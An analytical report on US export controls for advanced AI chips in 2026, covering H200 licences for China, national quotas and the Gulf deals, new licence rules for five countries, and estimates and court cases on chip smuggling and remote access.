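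Other evidence about the review is mixed. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, but those are the companies' own ratings. Mast also said that Nvidia's applications named two suspected smuggling fronts, Maginfra and New Matrix, but he did not establish that BIS had approved sales through them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who say that Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals. Nvidia says the process took more than half a year and came with strict conditions. Commerce points to the extra requirements in the January rule, and a BIS spokesperson said that several agencies take part in each decision.

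### Delivered and sold

The records Mast released date from 11 May 2026 and list every approved transaction as "Approved, not shipped." Reuters reported the same month that about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy the H200 and that none had received any. On 14 July Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported Kessler's estimate that a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong.

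Sales rose soon afterwards. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) carries the Reuters account of the call. Kress did not say how many chips were sold, but $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 H200s at $25,000 each, 80,000 at $30,000, or 60,000 at $40,000.

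Prices inside China are higher. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a university bought two H200 cards in October for 437,350 yuan each, or more than $60,000. If Nvidia had charged that much, the $2.4 billion would represent fewer than 40,000 chips. But the university probably bought from a reseller, so 60,000 to 96,000 is more likely. That is at most about a ninth of the number BIS had approved for Nvidia and AMD together by May.

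AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the matter who say about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter, because at $30,000 each the chips would cost $18 billion, more than seven times as much. Earlier sales cannot explain the difference, because the quarter began less than two weeks after Kessler called shipments trivial.

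The stockpile figure of 600,000 chips also exceeds the number Nvidia is known to have licences for. At least 300,000 of the chips approved by 11 May were AMD's, which leaves at most about 580,000 for Nvidia. Chips stored in Hong Kong need licences too, because US rules treat it as part of China. BIS may have approved more sales after May, and Nvidia may have moved chips to Hong Kong without yet recording a sale. Otherwise, the 600,000 figure is too high or some of those chips arrived without a licence. The $2.4 billion figure comes from Nvidia's own accounts and is better evidence of what the company sold.

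Inquisitr reports that customers in China and Hong Kong provided about 9.5 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter. That share would be $5.4 billion even at the $57 billion Nvidia took in during the same quarter of 2025, so more than half of the revenue from these customers came from products other than licensed H200s.

Nvidia can also sell China chips too weak to need a licence, and the 50 percent cap does not apply to them. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, graphics cards that comply with the rules, at list prices totalling over $35 billion. If each card had a TPP of 2,000, to take an illustrative figure, 3 million of them would match the processing performance of about 380,000 H200s, though they would be harder to combine into one large training system. Orders on this scale could still add more computing power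 than the licensed H200 sales, and the licence figures do not include them.

### Beijing's limits on imports

The Chinese government is responsible for most of the gap between approvals and deliveries. It wants to reduce China's reliance on American technology, which is relevant to the American claim that chip sales keep China dependent. However, it has not banned the H200 outright. According to a July report in The Information that Reuters later summarised, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and they wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference.

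Chinese developers most need American chips for training across large clusters, where Chinese accelerators lag furthest. The permits let them buy American chips for that work and leave the growing market for inference to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers.

Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that ByteDance and Tencent had received chips as Beijing loosened its block, but that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which could not supply enough power to run them. At 700 watts each, the reported stockpile of 600,000 H200s would draw 420 megawatts. A data centre for them would need about 840 megawatts in all, close to a tenth of Hong Kong's peak electricity demand.

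One of AsiaOne's sources said that by early November several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. If "several" means five, the total is about 50,000 chips, which fits the estimate from Nvidia's sales. Small quantities had also come in through intermediaries. The Chinese government had still not approved large-scale imports.

Chinese companies would probably have bought many more H200s if their government had let them. In late October a seller in mainland China offered an eight-chip H200 server for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, though the price also partly reflects a worldwide shortage of AI chips.

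### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November 2026, five days after Huang resigned, Kress told investors that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. The government had issued its rule on remote access the day before. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called that rule the first policy response to the scandal over Huang. The rule did not ban H200 sales. Nvidia chose to stop shipping and could resume without any change in the law.

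Nvidia may have stopped selling AI chips to China for several reasons. It faced congressional hearings and a public scandal over China, and Beijing was blocking most of the chips anyway. Nvidia had also just created a board committee to oversee export controls and national security policy. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Harvey Jones, the company's first chair, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". Demand elsewhere exceeded supply, so giving up these sales would cost the company little.

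The administration has not followed Nvidia's lead. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), published on 20 November, reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent opposed further limits on sales of older Nvidia chips to China, although he had fought Commerce for action against Megaspeed and his department had helped direct the rule on remote access. The January rule remains in force. AMD, which also holds licences, has said it complies with US export law.

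### Chips as a bargaining counter

The H200 licences resulted partly from trade diplomacy. Reuters describes them as an arrangement "negotiated by Washington and Beijing". Bessent and Lutnick had already linked the resumption of H20 sales in July 2025 to talks in which China agreed to release exports of rare-earth magnets. American manufacturers use these magnets in cars, aircraft and weapons, and China makes most of the world's supply.

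The argument for trading chips for magnets starts from American dependence on China, which showed in 2025 that it could slow American factories by withholding magnets. The United States needs something to offer in return while it builds other sources. It gives up less by selling a chip that is a generation or two old than by selling its best one, and it can stop issuing licences if China breaks its promises. The 2018 Act leaves room for such a trade because it allows export controls that further American foreign policy as well as those that protect national security.

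Opponents reply that a control adopted for security reasons should change only when those reasons change. An H200 traded for magnets will also work for years after delivery, while China can stop shipping the magnets at any time. The United States has also asked the Netherlands and Japan, on security grounds, to give up sales of chipmaking machines to China, and they have less reason to do so if Washington trades away its own controls.

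Bargaining can also encourage each government to create new restrictions to have something to trade away. In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Ten days later, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, and that November the two governments suspended both measures for a year. In return for suspending a security rule, the United States got access to minerals that it had mostly had before.

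The disagreement is largely about how much harm H200s would do in China's hands. The United States gives up little by trading them for magnets if the harm is small, but magnets are poor compensation if the chips would bring China much closer to the American frontier in AI. Magnets also matter to security, because fighter aircraft need them.

The events of 2026 suggest that the H200 gave the United States little bargaining power. Chinese companies want the chip, but the Chinese government conducts the negotiations, and it has refused most of what the United States offered. Trump's announcement in December 2025 included a payment to the American government but no concession from China. Beijing might have valued an offer to relax the limits on chipmaking machines more, but that offer would have carried more risk.

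### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) would write the licence requirement for advanced chips into law, so BIS could no longer remove it by changing a regulation. Commerce would have to notify the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee before licensing such chips for China or another arms-embargoed country. Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution, much as it can with major arms sales.

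Mast's committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, with one member voting present, according to Roll Call (2026). The bill had a prominent opponent in the White House. Mast described his aim in February as "no Chinese military end-users," according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair* (2026). The bill has not become law.

Even if the bill became law, Congress would rarely be able to stop a sale. The president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales for decades and has never blocked one this way. The notices to Congress would probably have a greater effect. Under the present system, the public learned only in November which companies had permission to buy 879,868 chips, more than six months after BIS had approved them. The bill would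 give two committees that information while they could still object.

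## How many chips other countries may buy

Since the start of 2025, the United States has tried three approaches to controlling chip exports to countries other than China. The Biden administration wrote national quotas but left office before they applied. The Trump administration dropped the quotas and bargained with individual governments, above all in the Persian Gulf. In November 2026 it also began requiring licences for five more countries unless the buyer is American. Depending on the approach, the limits may apply to the number of chips in a country, their location, their owner or their user.

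### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to any country. It eased that requirement for most of the world, to a degree that varied by country.

Buyers in 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could import chips without a licence once they certified that they would keep the chips from restricted users. Licence applications for China and the other arms-embargoed countries still faced a presumption of denial. The remaining countries, more than 100, formed a middle group that included India, Brazil, Poland, Switzerland, Israel and the Gulf states.

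Each country in the middle group had an allocation of 790 million TPP through 2027. That is 49,899 H100s, or 21,944 of the newer B200s. BIS would presume approval of licence applications until the country reached its total, then refuse them. It could as much as double the total for a government that gave assurances about protecting the chips.

Small orders did not count towards the allocation. A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence if it dealt directly with the exporter and certified that it had not gone over the limit.

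Approved data centre operators were outside the allocation too. BIS had opened its "validated end-user" programme to data centres in October 2024. An operator applies once and, if approved, can receive chips without a licence for each shipment. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, four departments review each applicant, which must commit to extensive physical and digital security and may have to accept on-site inspections. The host government may also have to give assurances.

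The Diffusion Rule split this programme in two. Companies from the United States and the 18 partners could apply for "universal" status and build data centres almost anywhere, within limits on how they spread their chips. Other companies could apply for "national" status, with a separate limit for each country they built in.

| Route for a middle-group country | Limit, in H100s | What the limit applied to |
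|---|---|---|
| Small orders | About 1,700 a year | Each owner |
| Ordinary licences | About 50,000 to the end of 2027, or 100,000 with government assurances | The country |
| National validated operator | About 40,000 in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | Each company in each country |
| Universal validated operator | 7 percent of the company's computing power in one such country, 25 percent in all of them | The location of the company's chips |

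### One country's order for 100,000 chips

Suppose buyers in Poland had wanted 100,000 H100s by the end of 2027. They could have bought 49,899 with ordinary licences. If the Polish government had given assurances and BIS had doubled the allocation, they could have bought 99,798, and a single small order would have supplied the other 202.

Without assurances, Polish buyers would have had to import about 50,100 chips through small orders. Ten separately owned Polish organisations could have done this by each importing the maximum in 2025, 2026 and 2027, but their separate ownership would have made it hard to link the chips into one large training cluster.

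A Polish company with national validated status could have owned all 100,000 chips from January 2026 without using any of the national allocation. Its limit was 1.58 billion TPP at the end of 2025 and 1.9 billion at the start of 2026. A second validated company could have done the same, because BIS did not limit how many companies in a country could qualify.

An American cloud company with universal status could also have installed the chips in Poland if they made up no more than 7 percent of its computing power. The company would therefore have needed the equivalent of at least 1.43 million H100s in all.

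The country's order would be harder to fill with newer chips. 100,000 B200s total 3.6 billion TPP, more than four times the basic allocation, and a national validated operator could not have owned that many until the last quarter of 2026.

The allocation therefore capped only the chips in Poland whose owners had not passed a security review.

### The case for national quotas

BIS argued that exports to any country carry some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is an approved company in an allied country. A quota limits the possible loss. If smugglers divert a tenth of a country's chips, they get 5,000 under a quota of 50,000, but 50,000 if the country has no quota and buys 500,000. The quota also gives large buyers a reason to seek validated status and accept inspections, and their governments a reason to offer assurances.

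The small-order exemption weakened this protection. Twenty front companies importing the maximum could have collected about 34,000 H100s a year, and BIS would have relied mainly on the companies' own certificates and on notices from exporters. A country could also have bought replacements for chips it lost to smugglers, since chips it no longer had because of "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale" stopped counting towards its allocation.

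The other argument was that American companies might train their largest models in countries with cheap power and generous investors, where a host government could seize the chips or steal a model's weights. Under the rule, an American company with universal status and computing power equal to 1 million H100s had to keep at least half of it in the United States. It could place no more than 250,000 H100s' worth outside the United States and the 18 partners, and no more than 70,000 in any one country outside that group. BIS accepted that American developers might need large clusters abroad to keep their lead, so it set percentage limits instead of banning them. It put no new limits on foreign customers who used American models over a network.

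BIS expected 50,000 H100s to be enough for any work short of the frontier. That was a fair estimate, since that many chips running together at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about five months.

When BIS set limits for validated operators, it underestimated how fast the largest training clusters would grow. It meant the limits to stay about a year behind those clusters, and it set the 2027 limit at roughly 320,000 H100s. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in Indiana already has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. BIS planned annual reviews for the years after 2027, but it would have had to raise the limits sooner to keep the one-year gap.

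### Objections to the quotas, and why the rule was dropped

The grouping offended governments that considered themselves close allies. It put 10 members of the European Union in the favoured group and 17 in the middle one, although goods move freely among all 27. Poland, a NATO member, had the same status as countries that have no alliance with the United States. The European Commission objected on the day BIS announced the rule.

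BIS also gave every middle-group country the same allocation, so India would have had one H100 for every 28,000 people and Iceland one for every eight. An allocation based on population or economic output would have been fairer, but it would have given the largest countries enough chips for a frontier training cluster, which BIS was trying to prevent.

Nvidia and Oracle argued that quotas would send buyers to Chinese suppliers. This was unlikely for large orders in 2025, because Huawei could not make enough accelerators even for China. The argument was stronger for later years, because a government planning a national data centre needs to know that it can expand the data centre, and the rule set no allocation after 2027.

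When BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, it said the quotas would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

The administration also had a more immediate reason. Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day and then went to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where he announced a chip agreement far larger than the rule would have allowed.

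The rule of 19 November 2026 formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. According to Morrison Foerster, two parts survive, an exception for shipping chips abroad for manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule.

### The Gulf agreements

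Under the agreement with the UAE, the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 is to build a data centre campus with 5 gigawatts of power capacity, and American companies are to operate much of it. If it used as much power per unit of computing as the Indiana data centre, the full campus could hold the equivalent of about 3 million H100s, about 60 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the UAE. The campus's first large project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI. Its partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

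Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary version of the US-UAE agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would receive a fifth of them, and American companies building in the country would receive the rest. If the chips were B200s, the Americans' 400,000 would have the computing power of about 910,000 H100s. Under the Diffusion Rule's 7 percent limit, these companies would have needed computing power equivalent to about 13 million H100s in total to place just one year's chips in the UAE. Epoch AI's worldwide count was equivalent to little more than 15 million H100s at the start of 2026.

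In return, the UAE promised to align its security regulations with those of the United States, prevent diversion, and invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

Saudi Arabia buys chips mainly through Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In May 2025 Nvidia announced that Humain would buy several hundred thousand of its chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. AMD announced a separate venture with Humain for up to 500 megawatts of capacity. The US and Saudi governments signed an AI partnership that November, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington.

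The approvals came later and were much smaller. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that BIS had licensed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies in the UAE, after the Emiratis made firm plans for matching investments. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if they met security and reporting requirements.

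For G42, 35,000 chips is about a third of its reported annual share, but it is more than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole UAE through ordinary licences. The country's basic allocation would have been 790 million in total processing performance (TPP). At the B200's TPP, 35,000 chips come to 1.26 billion, and the accelerators in a GB300 have a higher TPP than the B200. The total would be twice as high if Commerce was counting each GB300 as a unit of two accelerators.

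Deliveries are harder to establish, because announcements usually describe plans. Microsoft was unusually precise in November 2025, when it said it had accumulated chips equivalent to 21,500 A100s in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration, and had received licences in September to ship the equivalent of another 60,400. Measured by TPP, the two amounts total about 26,000 H100s. That is under 3 percent of what American operators were to receive in a single year under the reported agreement, if their chips were B200s.

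Supporters of these agreements argue that a few very large sites are easy to inspect. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has said that an inspector can walk through a data centre and count the racks, which are too heavy to smuggle out unnoticed. Counting racks is a good answer to the worry about stolen hardware, but it can't show who is using the chips over a network, and it doesn't address the Biden administration's concern about training the largest models abroad. The agreements mainly limit who owns and operates the chips. They encourage American companies to build in the Gulf, where the Diffusion Rule would have restricted them.

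When Washington bargains country by country, it can ask each government for the commitments that matter most in its case, but other governments do not know what terms to expect. Under the Diffusion Rule, Poland knew how many chips it could buy until 2027. It cannot work out from the Gulf agreements what it would have to offer for 100,000 chips, or whether an investment in American data centres would count for more than better security.

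### The American AI Exports Program

Trump signed an executive order in July 2025 to create a more general route for foreign sales. He directed the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program and invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages. Each package combines chips and data centre equipment with data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for a particular use, such as health care or farming. Commerce began consulting companies on the details that October.

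The government can offer loans, guarantees and diplomatic help to the packages it selects, but it does not promise them export licences, because the order requires participants to comply with existing controls. The programme therefore does not change the limits on chip exports. A company could win financing for a data centre in Vietnam and still have to wait for BIS to license the processors.

The order's supporters hope that foreign buyers will choose American models and software along with the chips, which would make them more dependent on American suppliers than buying only the chips would. But some governments want American chips to run their own models, and a package that includes an American model may be worth less to them than the chips alone.

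### Licensing delays

Slow licensing can restrict exports even when officials intend to approve them. In the 2023 fiscal year, BIS took an average of 38 days to decide an application and denied about 2 percent. In August 2025, Reuters reported that thousands of applications, for goods of all kinds, were stalled. One official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. Reuters's sources blamed turmoil within the agency, while a spokesperson said the agency no longer rubber-stamped applications that raised serious security concerns.

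The Gulf companies G42 and Humain also waited about six months after the May 2025 announcements for their authorisations. Some of the delay was deliberate, because American officials wanted firm investment commitments first. Exporters cannot easily tell whether a delay means officials are bargaining, investigating a buyer or short of staff.

Delay is a poor way to limit exports. It affects harmless orders as much as dangerous ones, and it favors companies with access to senior officials who can speed up their applications. It also makes the published policy less believable to foreign buyers. A presumption of approval does little for a company that must start paying for its building and electricity before it knows when the chips will arrive.

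### The five countries added in November 2026

The rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes them as countries "which present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule also restores the older licence requirements for dozens of countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The Diffusion Rule had replaced those requirements with a worldwide one.

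The new requirement does not apply if the chips are for a company that is headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. In that case, the exporter only has to report the transaction. This exclusion applies to the five added countries but not to the Gulf, so Microsoft still needs a licence to bring advanced chips to Abu Dhabi but not to Johor, the hub of Malaysia's data centre industry.

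Under the rule, three companies could face different requirements for putting chips in the same building in Malaysia to serve the same Malaysian customers. Microsoft could import 100,000 chips without a licence, provided it stayed within the rule's remote-access limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies. A Malaysian company would need a licence for the same chips, and because the rule sets no quota, it would not know how many to expect. A Chinese-owned company in Malaysia would still face a presumption of denial.

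One practical reason to judge buyers by their headquarters is that American courts and regulators can reach an American parent company more easily than a foreign one. A large cloud provider also has far more to lose from a violation than a small reseller that can close overnight. But headquarters are only a rough guide to conduct. Many honest local companies will need licences, while a smuggler could try to qualify by setting up an American parent company, and BIS would have to detect the scheme from exporters' reports.

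The exclusion also helps American cloud companies commercially. A Malaysian start-up that needs computing power immediately can rent it from an American provider whose chips don't need a licence, while a local provider has to wait for approval. American companies may also put any share of their chips in the five countries. The Trump administration has dropped the Diffusion Rule's limits on moving training clusters abroad, at least for those countries.

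The rule also affects chip designers in these countries. Foundries and packaging plants must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data centre processors unless they have evidence otherwise. BIS now allows fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country that needs licences. A Singaporean company that designs a chip for another purpose may find it harder to get the chip made.

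Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that companies with pending or ongoing sales had 90 days to obtain licences. Morrison Foerster read the period more narrowly, as applying to data centres that already supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Shipments already on their way to a buyer have a separate, conditional 30-day grace period.

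BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and it may respond with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or temporary export bans on the people involved. These measures put pressure on governments, whereas the licence requirement applies to individual sales.

### How the five governments and their industries responded

A Singapore government spokesperson said on 16 November that the country does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The next day Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore could help the United States check how companies there use AI chips (Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng (2026),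 in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Singapore may hope to get easier licensing in return for inspections, much as a single data centre can under the validated end-user programme.

Brazilian officials began by assessing the impact of the US chip restrictions, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). In *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, Queiroz (2026) stressed that the measure was a licence requirement, not an embargo, but warned that it could affect the federal government's purchase of a supercomputer, as well as the private data centres that Brazil is encouraging through its Redata programme.

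Brazil is an odd addition to a list of Southeast Asian trading hubs. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) noted that BIS had not explained the choice, and suggested that the most likely reason was a large TikTok data centre under construction at the port of Pecém. TikTok's founder, ByteDance, already needed a licence to buy advanced chips in Brazil because it is Chinese, but a Brazilian company could have bought them without one and rented them to ByteDance. If that was the concern, the remote-access part of the rule already deals with it for large amounts of computing power, so the separate requirement for Brazil mainly adds a check on Brazilian companies with no Chinese customers.

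Malaysia has said the most of the five and may have the most at stake. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021 (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators on 18 November to follow the new restrictions. His ministry planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once Washington officially explained its requirements, and it was investigating alleged re-exports (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)). The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported a call for guidance and support for companies facing the new licences.

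Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was less accommodating. He told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not let them extend to investors from China or elsewhere, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported. He said the condition was that American companies making chips in Malaysia could export them only to the United States. The November rule instead requires licences for advanced chips going into Malaysia and exempts American buyers. Anwar may have been describing a separate demand in trade talks, or he may have confused the two. Either way, he made clear that Malaysia wants to keep both American and Chinese investors. He mentioned a $15 billion project by Google and said the country had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor industry.

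On the same day, Johari said that Malaysian authorities lack proper records of who bought American AI chips, although Malaysia has required permits to re-export them since July 2025. He had therefore asked the United States for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). BIS will learn many of these names from licence applications and exporters' reports. American law normally keeps such information confidential, so the Commerce Department would have to decide that sharing it with Malaysia was in the national interest.

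## Chips that reach restricted users through smuggling or rental

Licence records leave out much of the computing power that Chinese developers get from American chips. Smugglers can divert chips that an exporter lawfully sold to another buyer. Subsidiaries of Chinese companies can buy chips for data centres outside China. Chinese developers can also rent another firm's chips and use them over a network, which was generally legal until November 2026.

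### Diversion, subsidiaries and remote access

Smuggling puts the chips in China, where the new owner can use them for years, for any purpose, and the US government can't take them back. Chips rented remotely stay in a country such as Malaysia, and their owner can cut the customer off. But the customer can still copy the results to China. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights fits in a 70-gigabyte file, so a developer can train it on rented chips abroad and then run it on whatever chips the developer has in China.

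The legal gap for rented chips dates from January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. BIS reaffirmed this view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Chinese companies have used the gap for years. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlytek, a speech-recognition company on the Entity List, rented access to Nvidia A100s through third parties. Tang and Tran call cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips.

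The law has been stricter with subsidiaries that buy their own chips, because exporters need a licence to sell to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the chips are going. BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026, which ended the confusion left by the AI Diffusion Rule, implies that this requirement had never lapsed and that any unlicensed sales in the meantime were violations. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent, but a criminal conviction requires proof that the exporter broke the law wilfully. A defendant could point out that BIS had left it unclear for a year whether a licence was needed.

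The November 2026 rule may reopen other old deals. Morrison Foerster warns that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. An operator that thought it was lawfully renting out chips could now face questions about how it obtained them.

### Estimates of smuggling

The best-known estimate, made in 2025 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. CNAS relied on press reports of smuggling deals and other public evidence. The range is wide because nobody knows what share of the trade such evidence captures. Nvidia probably sold 60,000 to 96,000 H200s to China under licence in its latest quarter, which is well below the central figure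 but far above the low end.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a much larger figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts for the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China. That is about 1.1 million H200s or 750,000 B200s if the figure covers the power of whole data centres, and twice as many if it covers the chips alone. The figure appears to be a running total, so it does not directly contradict an estimate for 2024 alone.

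Much of the evidence of smuggling is private. SemiAnalysis has consistently counted fewer chips in data centres outside China than have left factories. The missing chips could be in China, but some could be in unreported data centres or in storage. Huang told senators in December that computers with Nvidia chips often stay in their boxes for weeks or months. If factories shipped a million accelerators a month and buyers took two months to install them, a count of working chips would miss 2 million even without any smuggling.

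The firm's public evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. Nanos and colleagues themselves give the main innocent explanation, which is that Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures, but not as an export to China in Taiwan's. The category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence. The ratio therefore mostly reflects how much of the trade takes an indirect route, and it could be just as high if every server were legal.

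Their argument from prices is better. The servers recorded for Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, and the average jumped in 2026. Ordinary servers cost far less, so many of these probably contained AI chips. Some could have held chips too weak to need a licence, and customs declarations may sometimes count a whole rack as one unit. Licensed H200s are a less likely explanation, because Nvidia has to send them through the United States.

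SemiAnalysis finds at least $11 billion of this trade in the public statistics for 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight AI chips, that would be about 220,000 chips, which would need 0.3 to 0.45 gigawatts. Even if all of them were smuggled, they would account for less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest would have to come from earlier years or from routes that these statistics miss. The evidence for the rest is in data that the firm sells to subscribers.

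### What the court cases add

Criminal cases involve fewer chips but provide firmer evidence. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would end up using the machines. That October Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s that they had exported or tried to export.

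A much larger American case has not yet gone to trial. In March 2026, the Justice Department announced charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Liaw co-founded the server maker Super Micro Computer. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that prosecutors accused the three of helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. Super Micro is not a defendant and says it cooperated with investigators.

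The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes a new indictment that prosecutors obtained on 8 December 2026. The indictment adds Shuwei Shao, a Chinese national, as a defendant. Prosecutors accuse Shao of financing the purchase of servers and coordinating their shipment to China.

The table converts the dollar figures into chips at $30,000 for a single chip and $400,000 for an eight-chip server.

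| Evidence | Reported size | Approximate number of chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas case | $160 million | 5,000 | Guilty pleas; includes attempted exports |
| Super Micro case | $2.5 billion | 50,000 | Allegation awaiting trial |
| CNAS, for 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | 140,000 (central estimate) | Estimate from public evidence |
| Nanos and colleagues | More than 1.5 gigawatts | 750,000 or more | Estimate, largely from private data |

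Investigators catch only some smugglers, so the criminal cases suggest a minimum number of smuggled chips. If prosecutors prove the Super Micro case, CNAS's low figure of 10,000 chips will be hard to defend unless nearly all of those servers moved after 2024. The SemiAnalysis total would require at least fifteen schemes as large as the one alleged in the Super Micro case. That is possible over several years, but nothing in the court record is close to that total.

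### Huang's admission and the Megaspeed case

In May 2025 Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that Nvidia's largest systems weighed nearly two tons. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). By then Nvidia had reinstated him as chief executive after Trump intervened. He blamed a supply chain in which the culprit might be a "customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*).

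The Texas guilty pleas had already shown that people smuggled Nvidia chips, and Huang did not estimate how many chips were smuggled. But his admission means Nvidia can no longer oppose tighter controls by denying that smuggling happens.

Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, wrote that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China", and he told senators that Nvidia had found no proof that the Singapore cloud company was doing so. Five days later, prosecutors alleged that Shao and the other defendants had diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, including some with ties to the Chinese military. Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, notes that prosecutors did not accuse Nvidia or Huang of direct involvement. Megaspeed had said in November that it cooperated with BIS inspections and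 had hired an American law firm to review its compliance.

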